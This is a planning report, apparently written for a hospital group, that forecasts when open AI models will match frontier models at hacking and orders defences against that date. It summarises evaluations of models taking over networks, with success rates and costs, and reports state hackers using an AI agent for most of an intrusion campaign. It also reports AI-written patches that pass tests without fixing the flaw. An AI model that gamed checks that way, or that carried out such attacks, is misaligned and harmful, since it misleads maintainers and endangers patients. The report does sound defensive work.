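The forecast for Mythos 5 was right. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Mythos 5 at attacking networks, came out in November 2026, within the forecast range. AISI had published the lag in July, so nobody had adjusted it to fit this case.

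One success is still weak evidence, since a method that works only half the time has an even chance of passing a single test. A success by chance was also more likely because the range was three months wide and Chinese developers were releasing a strong open model every month or two.

The result also depends on the starting date. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks. If the capability level dates from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, the range runs from 7 August to 7 November, and Kimi's weights arrived near the end of that range or just after it.

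In another case, the method would have slightly overestimated the time available. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones about three months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, but the hospital would have used the method to estimate at least four months.

AISI had also warned in July that its figure was "not predictive" of whether open models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. The open models it had tested were catching up with closed models from November 2025 to February 2026, before those jumps. Applying the same lag to Mythos 5 therefore meant assuming that open developers could repeat a jump as quickly as they had followed gradual progress. They did so for network attacks, but the next jump could still come from a technique that takes longer to copy.

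### Defences that take longer than the lag

If a defence's lead time is longer than the lag and the adoption delay combined, the latest start date falls before the frontier model appears, so an organisation that waits for a demonstration starts too late. For example, if the lag is five months and there is no adoption delay, a defence that takes twelve months and is started on the day of the announcement leaves seven months of exposure.

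A slow defence must also withstand stronger attacks than anyone can demonstrate when work on it starts. Suppose the hospital begins an 18-month project today and the lag is five months. On the day the project finishes, attackers will be able to download models as good as the frontier models of 13 months from now. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling at a steady rate, the growth by then is:

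growth in task length = 2^((lead time − lag) ÷ doubling time)

With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the result is 2^(13 ÷ 4.7), or 6.8. If today's best model can carry out an attack that would take an expert 20 hours, the finished defence has to cope with attacks that would take an expert 136 hours, more than three working weeks. Today's open models are five months behind the best model, so the growth from their level is about 14-fold.

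#### Choosing a doubling time

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length of hacking task that models complete 80% of the time, using no more than 2.5 million tokens, has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so task length would grow six- to ninefold over 13 months.

The estimated doubling time depends more on the period measured than on the choice of models. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. Planners should use the recent figure because the long-run average includes years of slower progress.

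The newest evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models mainly on software and research tasks, which updated its measurements with much longer tasks in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months and reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. AISI had calculated 4.2 months from METR's earlier data, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included.

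| Estimate | Doubling time in months | Growth over 13 months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking, November 2025 | 8 | 3.1-fold |
| Lyptus Research, hacking, since 2024 | 5.7 | 4.9-fold |
| AISI, hacking, February 2026 | 4.7 | 6.8-fold |
| METR, software, without Mythos Preview | 4.2 | 8.5-fold |
| METR, software, with Mythos Preview | 4.0 | 9.5-fold |

Seven- to tenfold is a sensible assumption for an 18-month defence. It may be too low, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than AISI's trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether a new, faster trend had begun.

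The tests are also running out of hard tasks. Only six of AISI's hacking tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests could not show the longest task it could manage. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities METR tracks are getting harder to measure too. Figures for how long people take on long tasks are often guesses. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

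#### Levels that no model has reached

For a capability that does not exist yet, the planner has to estimate the frontier date as well:

months until the frontier reaches the level = doubling time × log₂(task length needed ÷ task length today)

Suppose an attack would require a model to work on tasks eight times as long as today's best model can handle. That takes three doublings, or about 14 months at AISI's rate and 12 months at the four-month rate. After a five-month lag, open models would have the capability in 19 or 17 months. A defence that takes 18 months to build, if begun today, would be ready a month before open models have the capability at the slower rate and a month after at the faster one.

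This kind of estimate is much less certain than one that starts from a published result. AISI describes its trend as neither a prediction nor a fixed law. But when the lead time is that long, the hospital has to act on an estimate or accept that the defence will be late.

### Projecting GPT-6 Astra's result

The same steps give dates for the capability that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra showed on Zero Energy, in results that AISI published on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The hospital could describe this capability as follows:

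An AI model that anyone can download takes full control of a hardened company network in at least half its attempts, at under $500 per success. It starts inside the network with no login, and nobody is watching.

Everything except public access was already true of GPT-6 Astra. Thesis9 dates the two models' advance to about five months after Mythos Preview's in April, which puts the frontier date at roughly September 2026. Adding the lag to that date gives three dates.

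| | Lag | Open models arrive | What could move the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 months | January 2027 | Earlier if a better harness lets Kimi K3.1 Pro do it |
| Middle | 5 months | February 2027 | Later if Z.ai's GLM-5.5 slips or falls short |
| Late | 7 months | April 2027 | Later if the US chip rule widens the gap |

The early date requires a strong open release very soon, which could be Kimi K4 or GLM-5.5 if the chip rule doesn't delay them. Attackers might not need to wait for a new model, though. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed on Zero Energy in AISI's tests, but anyone can now give it better tools or more tokens, or train it further.

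The September starting date may also be too late. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July and failed, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. If so, the capability level dates from July and the range becomes November 2026 to February 2027.

The February estimate follows the pattern of Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. GLM-5.5 is the most obvious candidate to bring the capability, because it could come out in the first quarter of 2027 even with the chip rule. If it lacks the capability, the arrival date will depend on another developer's release. An open capability usually arrives on the day a particular model comes out, so some dates in a calculated range are more likely than others.

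The late date depends most on computing power. If the gap between Chinese and American models grows to nine months, as Ahmed suggests it might, the estimated arrival moves to June. Requiring a higher success rate would also make the date later. The first open model to take over Zero Energy may succeed only once in ten attempts. A hospital that would worry about even that rate should write "one attempt in ten" into its statement and plan for an earlier date.

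With no adoption delay, these arrival dates give the following deadlines for starting work:

| Lead time | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | December 2026 | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| 3 months | October 2026 | November 2026 | January 2027 |
| 12 months | January 2026 | February 2026 | April 2026 |
| 18 months | July 2025 | August 2025 | October 2025 |

A hospital that reads AISI's report in December 2026 and plans for the early date has time only for defences that take about a month. A twelve-month project started in December will finish eleven months after the early date and eight months after the late one. It's still worth starting, because each month of delay adds a month of exposure. The hospital needs temporary measures until the project is finished.

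None of these dates applies to breaking in from the internet, because the models in effect started inside Zero Energy. The hospital will have no frontier date from the range for that kind of attack until AISI tests attacks from outside and inside separately, which it plans to do in the next version.

### Errors that shift the dates

#### One average for every task

A single lag can be too long for some capabilities and too short for others. Kimi K3, for example, was much closer to the frontier at attacking networks than at writing exploits. The hospital should therefore calculate a separate date for each capability statement and use a wider date range where nobody has measured the lag.

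The same applies to doubling times. In METR's November tests, models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. For example, when they were asked to design new tests for AI models, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. A computer can easily check whether an exploit runs, so models probably improve quickly at hacking. Deciding which stolen files would put the most pressure on a hospital is harder to check, so models may improve at it more slowly.

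#### Release dates and laboratory dates

A capability exists inside a company before the public hears of it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of the model from 10 to 13 November, almost three weeks before publishing the result.

The planner should add a lag only to the kind of date it was measured from. AISI measured from one model's release to another's. If the hospital added four to seven months to the date of AISI's report on Zero Energy, it would expect open models between April and July 2027, three months later than the release date implies. Adding the same lag to the date when OpenAI's staff first used the model would make the forecast too early, at least for open developers who learn from public models. Someone who steals the weights doesn't have to wait for a release, so for theft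 the planner should use the date when staff first used the model.

After an early warning from a developer, such as OpenAI's about Astra, the hospital can approve a budget or start choosing a supplier before the model goes on sale, even though it can't calculate an exact arrival date from the warning.

#### Steady trends and sudden jumps

Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend. A hospital that had extended the trend at the start of 2026 would have expected a model this capable around November 2026, and equally capable open models between March and June 2027. But in August 2026, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, so every start date based on the trend would have been at least seven months late.

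Experts with far better data than a hospital have made the same error. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing.

AI may be speeding up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

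If hacking ability sped up by the same factor across the industry, a 4.7-month doubling time would shrink to 2.35 months. Over 13 months, task length would then grow 46-fold instead of sevenfold. METR's plausible range for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3, gives growth of 12-fold to about 315-fold. That range is too wide to design a defence around, and the speed-up may not apply equally to hacking or to other companies.

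The hospital can recalculate its dates whenever a new closed model does much better than expected. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months. For projects too long to redesign every few months, the hospital should favour defences that depend little on the attacker's skill. For instance, a remote attacker cannot reach a backup that stays disconnected from the network, even if the attacker's model improves faster than forecast.

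## From an available capability to actual attacks

The hospital group now knows roughly when anyone will be able to download a model with each capability on its list, but not how soon afterwards someone will use one against a hospital. Most of the calculations so far set this adoption delay to zero. To estimate it better, the group needs some idea of who the attackers are, what a new model adds to their abilities, and how quickly they adopted earlier models.

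Defence plans often skip the step from an available capability to actual attacks. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, that even AI developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or inconsistent when they assess a model before release. These assumptions matter because the same help might greatly improve a beginner's attack but add almost nothing to an intelligence agency's.

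### Attackers by resources

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, sorted hacking operations into five levels of operational capacity (OC) by the people, time and money behind them. The first four columns of the table summarise the definitions given in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). RAND did not match the levels to AI models, so the last column is an inference from what each kind of access costs and who can monitor it.

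| Level | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers | Access that helps them most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | A public model with weak safeguards, later a small model on a home computer |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | A large open model that someone else hosts |
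| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal gangs; also insiders | A large open model on private servers |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-backed groups | A large open model, or a closed one through false accounts |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities | An unreleased model, through theft |

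OC1 attackers have the most to learn from a model, but they can't host a large one, so they depend on models that others host until a capable one fits on a gaming computer. An OC3 gang can rent servers to run its own. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe notes that GLM-5.2 runs on eight data-centre chips, which a gang could keep in a warehouse. He expects criminals to sell access to private copies, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. If that happens, OC1 attackers will get large open models without waiting for one that fits on a gaming computer.

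At the other end, OC5 operations already have expertise years ahead of anything public, so a downloadable model adds little beyond extra labour.

The levels describe operations rather than the organisations that run them, so an intelligence agency can run an OC2 operation against a minor target. Even the most capable states run only a handful of OC5 operations. A hospital group is unlikely to be the target of one, so it should plan mainly for OC1 to OC3.

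RAND acknowledges that rating attackers on a single scale is a simplification. Zhang instead rates them separately on technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Separate ratings are useful for AI because a model supplies skill and knowledge much more readily than the other four. A gang with money and a way to launder ransoms, but few good hackers, may gain more from a new model than its OC level suggests.

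### A risk model in numbers

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the nonprofit SaferAI, estimate harm by multiplying four terms:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × harm per success

Murray and colleagues apply the formula to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. One scenario covers OC3 ransomware gangs that break into companies of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in internet-facing software, then steal and encrypt their data. They estimate that in a world without useful AI, 10 such gangs would each make 200 attempts a year and succeed about 10% of the time, which gives a total of 200 successful attacks a year.

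The ten gangs are a small part of the ransomware trade. Murray and colleagues started with about 700 gangs and kept only those with the right size, victims, extortion method and method of breaking in. The estimates are very uncertain, with 90% ranges of 1 to 40 gangs and 75 to 500 attempts.

AI can change every term:

- **Attackers.** More people can take part if a model supplies the skill they lack.
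- **Attempts.** An average attempt takes four or five person-days, largely because someone has to sit at a keyboard and work through the victim's network. By that reckoning a ten-person gang can manage about 150 attempts a year, and an AI agent that does the keyboard work would raise the limit.
- **Success rate.** An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so small improvements compound. Murray and colleagues give the gang a 60% chance of getting in, 50% of running its code, 70% of gaining administrator rights and 65% of reaching other machines. Together these come to 14%. If AI adds ten percentage points to each, the result is 25%.
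- **Harm.** A model could help find the most damaging files or negotiate the ransom.

The next table combines the study's starting estimates with an assumed harm of $1 million per success. The figures with AI are an illustration, not a forecast.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 15 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 400 |
| Success rate | 10% | 18% |
| Successful attacks per year | 200 | 1,080 |
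| Harm at $1 million each | $200 million | $1.08 billion |

Total harm grows more than fivefold, even though no term more than doubles. If 50,000 organisations are equally likely victims, each one's yearly risk of becoming a victim rises from 0.4% to 2.2%.

Adoption is usually gradual, however. Suppose no new gangs appear and only two of the original ten start using AI. Those two succeed 72 times a year each and the other eight 20 times each, for a total of 304. National statistics would show an increase of about 50%, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary bad year. But the victims of those two gangs would already face the new kind of attack.

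The model also needs a term for access. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use the AI without restrictions, and suggest multiplying the estimate by the chance that they can. For most gangs, that chance is close to zero while only vetted users have the AI, and close to one after an open release.

In the study's results, the AI of autumn 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. No single factor dominated, and the number of attempts was never the main cause, partly because more attacks attract more police attention. In the ransomware scenarios, AI drew more gangs to small companies but hardly any more to large ones. The hospital group's clinics are about the size of the study's small companies, so they may also attract more gangs.

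These results are tentative. Nine human experts estimated the effects of AI in the small-company ransomware scenario, but a language model simulating experts supplied the estimates for the other scenarios. Where both gave estimates, the humans expected much larger increases in risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues did not account for any response by defenders, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

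### What attackers have done so far

The best-documented case of attackers adopting AI involved a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. Just Security notes that the hacking tools were relatively unsophisticated and that only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. In the risk model's terms, AI seems to have raised the number of attempts more than the success rate.

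Anthropic could investigate the campaign because the requests ran through its servers. If the hackers had run an open model on their own machines, no AI company would have had logs of the requests. The shortage of public reports about attacks with open models is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

Many critical software flaws were disclosed in October 2026, including PHP2Shell and one involving GitLab, a platform for storing code. People began to call the month "Black October", according to *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). But a flaw can be disclosed without being used in an attack, and much of the increase in disclosures came from people looking for flaws to fix.

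The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the 2026 total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws apparently about doubled, from at most about 700 in 2025 to about 1,400. The figures show no sign that AI has made the typical flaw more likely to be exploited, although attackers may still exploit more of the autumn's flaws later. Just Security gives a historical share of 5–6%, probably because it counts differently, so planners should follow one series over time.

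The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October is harder to interpret. The Record reported in November that hackers had taken about $6.3 billion and that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool was Binance's own and that the other steps needed no AI. Lambert adds that cryptocurrency companies have suffered large thefts for years, so they are a poor indicator of new dangers.

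The Binance case therefore provides little evidence of how fast attackers adopt AI. But the loss from that single successful attack equals more than 30 years of harm at the table's rate of $200 million a year. Murray and colleagues warn that rare disasters of this kind may account for much of the expected harm and that experts find them hard to estimate.

Sceptics also cite the public release of GPT-5.5 in the spring, which brought no catastrophe. This is reasonable evidence against immediate disaster from a monitored model of that strength, but little evidence about the effects of a stronger model without monitoring. GPT-5.5 was weaker at writing exploits than the version of Mythos that Glasswing's partners had, and its users had to get past OpenAI's safeguards. It had also been public for at most about two months when Epoch AI reviewed the sceptics' argument in June.

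### Whether open models favour attack or defence

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who often writes about open models, had argued before the October wave that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. Lambert thought incidents would have increased, but more as an acceleration than a sudden leap. The main evidence was that GLM-5.3 appeared to have reached Mythos's level and had caused little visible change more than a month after anyone could download it.

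At the end of October, Lambert largely stood by this view but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. Lambert also noted that a working exploit is only one step in an attack. For example, a criminal using Epoch AI's Firefox exploit would still need to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it.

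The risk model would also predict a quiet month if only a few gangs had started using the new AI model. Lambert's evidence counts against a sudden collapse, which some commentators had seemed to predict, but not against a gradual increase in attacks that hurts hospitals badly.

Saxe, writing shortly after GLM-5.2 came out, saw more danger in open models. Saxe argues that logging had held attackers back, because using a closed model risked exposing their methods and targets to investigators. A private copy of an open model removes that risk. But logging did not deter the Chinese hackers or the hacker in Tom Uren's account, who all used Claude. Open models probably matter most to careful criminals who had avoided AI because of the logs.

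Saxe concludes that governments and companies should give defenders the best models, even if attackers sometimes get access too. In Saxe's account, defenders had been fixing the flaws that AI found far faster than attackers exploited new ones. Epoch AI's review offers some support. Palo Alto Networks, a security company with access to Mythos Preview, reported that frontier models had done a year's worth of test attacks in under three weeks. But Epoch AI expected a big increase in successful attacks if a model like Mythos became widely available and defenders did not install fixes much faster.

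Clem Delangue stresses how much open models help defenders, while Henry Papadatos thinks attackers adapt faster. Each is probably right about a different kind of defender. When a browser maker uses AI to find and fix a flaw, automatic updates can protect most users within days, but a hospital with old equipment may have no update to install. The Next Web reports that Cisco has released open models that search code for vulnerabilities, but these help most where somebody can change the code.

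Attackers can also tolerate less reliable tools than defenders can. Kimi K3.1 Pro took over AISI's small company network in three of ten attempts, which is good enough for a gang that can try again. A hospital could not let a tool with that record change settings on systems that patients depend on. Zhang makes a similar point about unreliable tools and cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards thinking attackers would have the advantage, at least in the short term. For the next year or two, open models will probably help large software makers defend themselves but leave hospitals worse off, unless someone else runs the hospitals' defences.

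### Setting the adoption delay

Criminals quickly adopted new techniques even before AI could help them much. Murray and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, which found that an exploit usually spreads through criminal forums within a week of the patch's release. Criminals can therefore adopt a new tool within days when it fits methods they already use.

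The delay can be longer when old methods still work, because attackers then have little reason to learn new tools. The ransomware group Ghost has broken into servers through flaws catalogued in 2009 and 2010. In a survey that Murray and colleagues cite, exploited flaws accounted for 29% of ransomware attacks on companies with 100 to 250 employees, and stolen credentials, which gangs can buy, accounted for 30%.

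Reports of past attacks tend to make the delay look longer than it was, because investigations take time. Anthropic detected the Chinese campaign in September 2025 and announced it about two months later. If the first public report of an attack appears two months after a model's release, the true delay may have been close to zero.

The hospital should set the delay to zero if any of these is true:

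- Attackers already do the same thing by hand, and the model only makes it faster or cheaper.
- Someone has already used a comparable model in a real attack.
- Being late could endanger patients or cause damage that the hospital can't reverse.

In other cases, planners can reasonably assume a delay of one or two months before attacks, provided attackers would first have to build or learn something new. This figure is a judgement, because nobody has measured the delay well for open models.

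Zero is clearly right for two of the hospital's three capability statements, because criminals already turn patches into exploits and ransomware gangs already take over company networks by hand. The third, on finding unknown flaws in well-tested software, is less clear. Most gangs don't look for such flaws, since so many computers lack fixes for known ones. But the gang Cl0p has used unknown flaws in file-transfer products such as MOVEit, so a hospital that relies on such a product should use zero for this statement too.

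For its other software, the hospital might allow two months. If it expected open models to have the capability in June 2027, it could start work on a three-month defence in May instead of March. If an attack of this kind were confirmed before May, the hospital would have to drop the delay and start work at once.

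## Choosing cyber defences and the order to build them in

The hospital group has a date for each threat, but not enough money or staff to build every defence at once. It can sort the defences by build time and by how many capability levels each helps against. A defence that helps against several levels is a safer purchase because it stays useful if attackers' models improve faster than forecast.

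The group is planning for models that anyone can download to have the four abilities it described earlier. These models can nearly exploit the flaws that published fixes reveal, and they have been able to take over small networks since November 2026. The group expects them to become able to take over hardened networks between January and April 2027, and assumes they will be able to find unknown flaws from June 2027.

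| Defence | Lead time | Levels it helps against |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure reduction | 2–6 weeks | Published fixes and unknown flaws, on servers |
| Faster patching | 2–8 weeks | Published fixes |
| Disconnected backups | 1–3 months | All four |
| Strong authentication | 1–6 months | Small networks |
| AI-assisted search for flaws | 2–3 months | Small networks and unknown flaws, in the group's own software and settings |
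| Detection and response | 3 months | All four, if the response is fast enough |
| Segmentation | 4–12 months | All four, mainly by slowing the attacker |
| Replacing unsupported systems | 1–5 years | Published fixes and small networks |

The lead times are planning assumptions for an organisation with several thousand computers, and another hospital's could differ a lot.

### Defences that take weeks

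Exposure reduction means taking systems off the public internet and switching off services nobody needs. Attackers on the internet can't directly exploit a flaw in a server they can't reach, even if nobody else knows about it. This protection therefore doesn't weaken as models get better at finding flaws. Much of the work is finding out what the organisation owns, and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre puts a complete inventory first on its checklist. Exposure reduction fails when people forget a system, such as a supplier's remote-maintenance link, or reopen one for convenience. It also does little to protect browsers and email, which have to accept material from outside.

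Faster patching stops attacks on flaws that already have a fix. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that in 2025 the public register gained more than 40,000 vulnerabilities, while the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws gained about 400. About 40 of those 400 were zero-days when attackers first used them, so in roughly nine cases out of ten the flaw was already known. But the catalogue lists a flaw only after an attack, so a hospital can't wait for a listing before patching a system that faces the internet.

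Switching on automatic updates for office computers takes days. Servers take longer because staff have to test the updates, and updates to medical equipment may need the manufacturer's approval. Patching fails when an update breaks something, when nobody restarts the computer, or when attackers exploit the flaw before a fix is available.

Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed how easily that last failure can happen. GLM-5.3, an open model, built exploits for roughly $1,000 each before users had the fixes. Earlier in the year, Anthropic spent about $4,000 to get two crude Firefox exploits from Claude Opus 4.6, and they worked only in a test environment. The experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but GLM-5.3 had clearly passed what a leading closed model could do a few months before.

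A hospital that installs every Firefox update on the day it is released is therefore still exposed between the corrected code becoming public and the update's release. Only the browser's developers can prevent this, by delivering fixes sooner or hiding them until release. The hospital can limit the damage by not letting anyone browse the web from an administrator's account.

Strong authentication makes a stolen password useless on its own. The best kind uses a physical security key or a passkey (a login stored on the user's device) that works only on the real website. Codes sent by text message are weaker because a caller can talk someone into reading one out. Administrators and remote users can switch within a month, but a full switch takes longer because hospital wards share computers. The defence fails if an old system still accepts a password alone, or if the help desk resets a login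 for a convincing impostor. It also can't stop an attacker who takes over a computer where someone has already logged in.

Disconnected backups let the hospital recover from a break-in however the attacker got in, though they don't prevent one. Making a first copy of the most important data takes about a month, and a full test of restoring it takes longer. Attackers often look for backups and delete those they can reach. They may also have entered the network before the oldest backup was made, so the hospital should keep some old copies. Backups don't help against a gang that threatens to publish stolen patient records.

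### Defences that take months or years

Detection and response means noticing an attacker inside the network and cutting them off before they finish. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to take over AISI's hardest range. A security team that works from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays is away for 14 hours overnight and 62 hours over the weekend, so an attack that began on Friday evening could be over by Saturday morning. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported a case outside the laboratory in which, according to researchers at Dream, someone used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

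To respond at that speed, the hospital has to authorise software in advance to disconnect a computer or lock an account, with people reviewing the decision afterwards. An outside company can usually provide round-the-clock monitoring within about three months. The main danger is a false alarm, which would be a nuisance if it disconnected a billing clerk's computer but could kill someone if it disconnected the system that shows patients' heart rhythms. Clinical systems therefore need to be exempt, though an attacker who learns this may target them. It is still unknown by how much detection would slow the best models.

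Network segmentation divides a network so that, for example, a computer in the billing office can't reach a scanner or the backup store. Separating the most important parts takes about four months. Separating the whole network takes about a year, because staff first have to learn which systems need to exchange data. Segmentation fails when one administrator's login works everywhere or when staff allow too many exceptions. Both Astra models got through a network with three separate account systems, so defenders can no longer rely on segmentation to stop the strongest attackers. It can still slow an attack, which helps if someone can respond in the extra time.

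Manufacturers no longer publish fixes for unsupported systems, so new flaws in them are never fixed. Replacing a hospital's unsupported equipment can take years because it is expensive and doctors have to approve the new machines. The effort is partly wasted if the old machine stays connected "just in case", or if the new one has only a few years of support left. Until the replacement arrives, the hospital can put the old machine on a small separate network and allow only the connections it needs.

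### Searching for one's own flaws

AI can also help defenders find flaws before attackers do. Project Glasswing is the largest test of this so far, and its results depend heavily on who has to fix the flaws.

According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes some of them, including a memory error that had been in the browser for 20 years. Mozilla employs engineers who know the code and delivers updates automatically.

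Many other open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. By early June, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to such projects, and their maintainers had fixed 97. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists 37,966 findings as of 2 November. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of these to maintainers in 680 projects, and the maintainers had published fixes for 629, about one in eight of those reported. The share fixed had doubled since June, but the number of reported flaws still unfixed had tripled to about 4,500.

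VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted only the entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard also includes fixes by maintainers who never answered the vulnerability report, and its total rose from 421 to 629. Anthropic added 11,813 findings over the same two months, far more than were fixed by either count.

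We can't conclude that 98% of the findings remain dangerous, because outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those valid. Some valid findings are duplicates or issues that maintainers don't intend to fix. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The ledger also leaves out fixes that Glasswing's partners make to their own products. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June, and nobody outside can see how many they fixed.

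Checking the findings is slow too. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which the company had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. Anthropic now sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them, which leaves the checking to the maintainers. VulnCheck writes that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 such reports, rated six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine.

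AI doesn't yet reliably write the fixes either. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws under varying conditions. The models often blocked only some of the ways to reach a flaw, or passed the tests without removing its cause. Newer models may do better, but a hospital shouldn't install an AI-written fix on a clinical system until an engineer has reviewed it.

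For a hospital, the unfixed flaws matter most. Findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600 between September and November, which VulnCheck attributes to other people finding the same flaws while reports are pending. Attackers with a good open model might find them too. So far, VulnCheck has seen attackers exploit only 2 of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, so the danger is mostly in the future.

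A hospital writes little software itself and can't repair its suppliers' products, so it should use AI to look for flaws mainly in its own settings, internet-facing systems and the few programs its staff have written. Digital Watch reports that the NCSC also recommends starting with the external attack surface and having both AI and people check the results. The NCSC also warns about leaking information to the company that hosts the model and about letting a model act freely on live systems. The search should produce no more findings than staff can fix. Cornelißen's own small scanning service checks every finding before reporting it. According to the service, projects have fixed 80% of its 120 reports.

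### What official bodies advise

In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies recommended five actions: reduce the attack surface, speed up patching, deal with unsupported systems, strengthen control over who can log in to what, and prepare for incidents. The US National Security Agency's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) describes these actions as "not new" but now urgent, and also urges defenders to use AI. It gives no lead times. A hospital that worked through the list in order would reach login controls fourth, although the administrators' share of that work takes only a month.

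The NCSC had given more specific advice in May. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, warned of a coming "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovers flaws that have sat in software for years, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that Whitehouse recommended starting with devices at the edge of the network, then working inwards to cloud services and on-site machines. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* explains that organisations should install updates by default, with exceptions for safety-critical systems. In a hospital, those exceptions could cover thousands of devices.

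In Risky Business' *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*, Whitehouse argues that faster patching isn't enough and that organisations also need fewer internet-facing systems and better-designed networks. New Zealand's NCSC (2026) advises defenders to make sure they can detect and contain an intruder.

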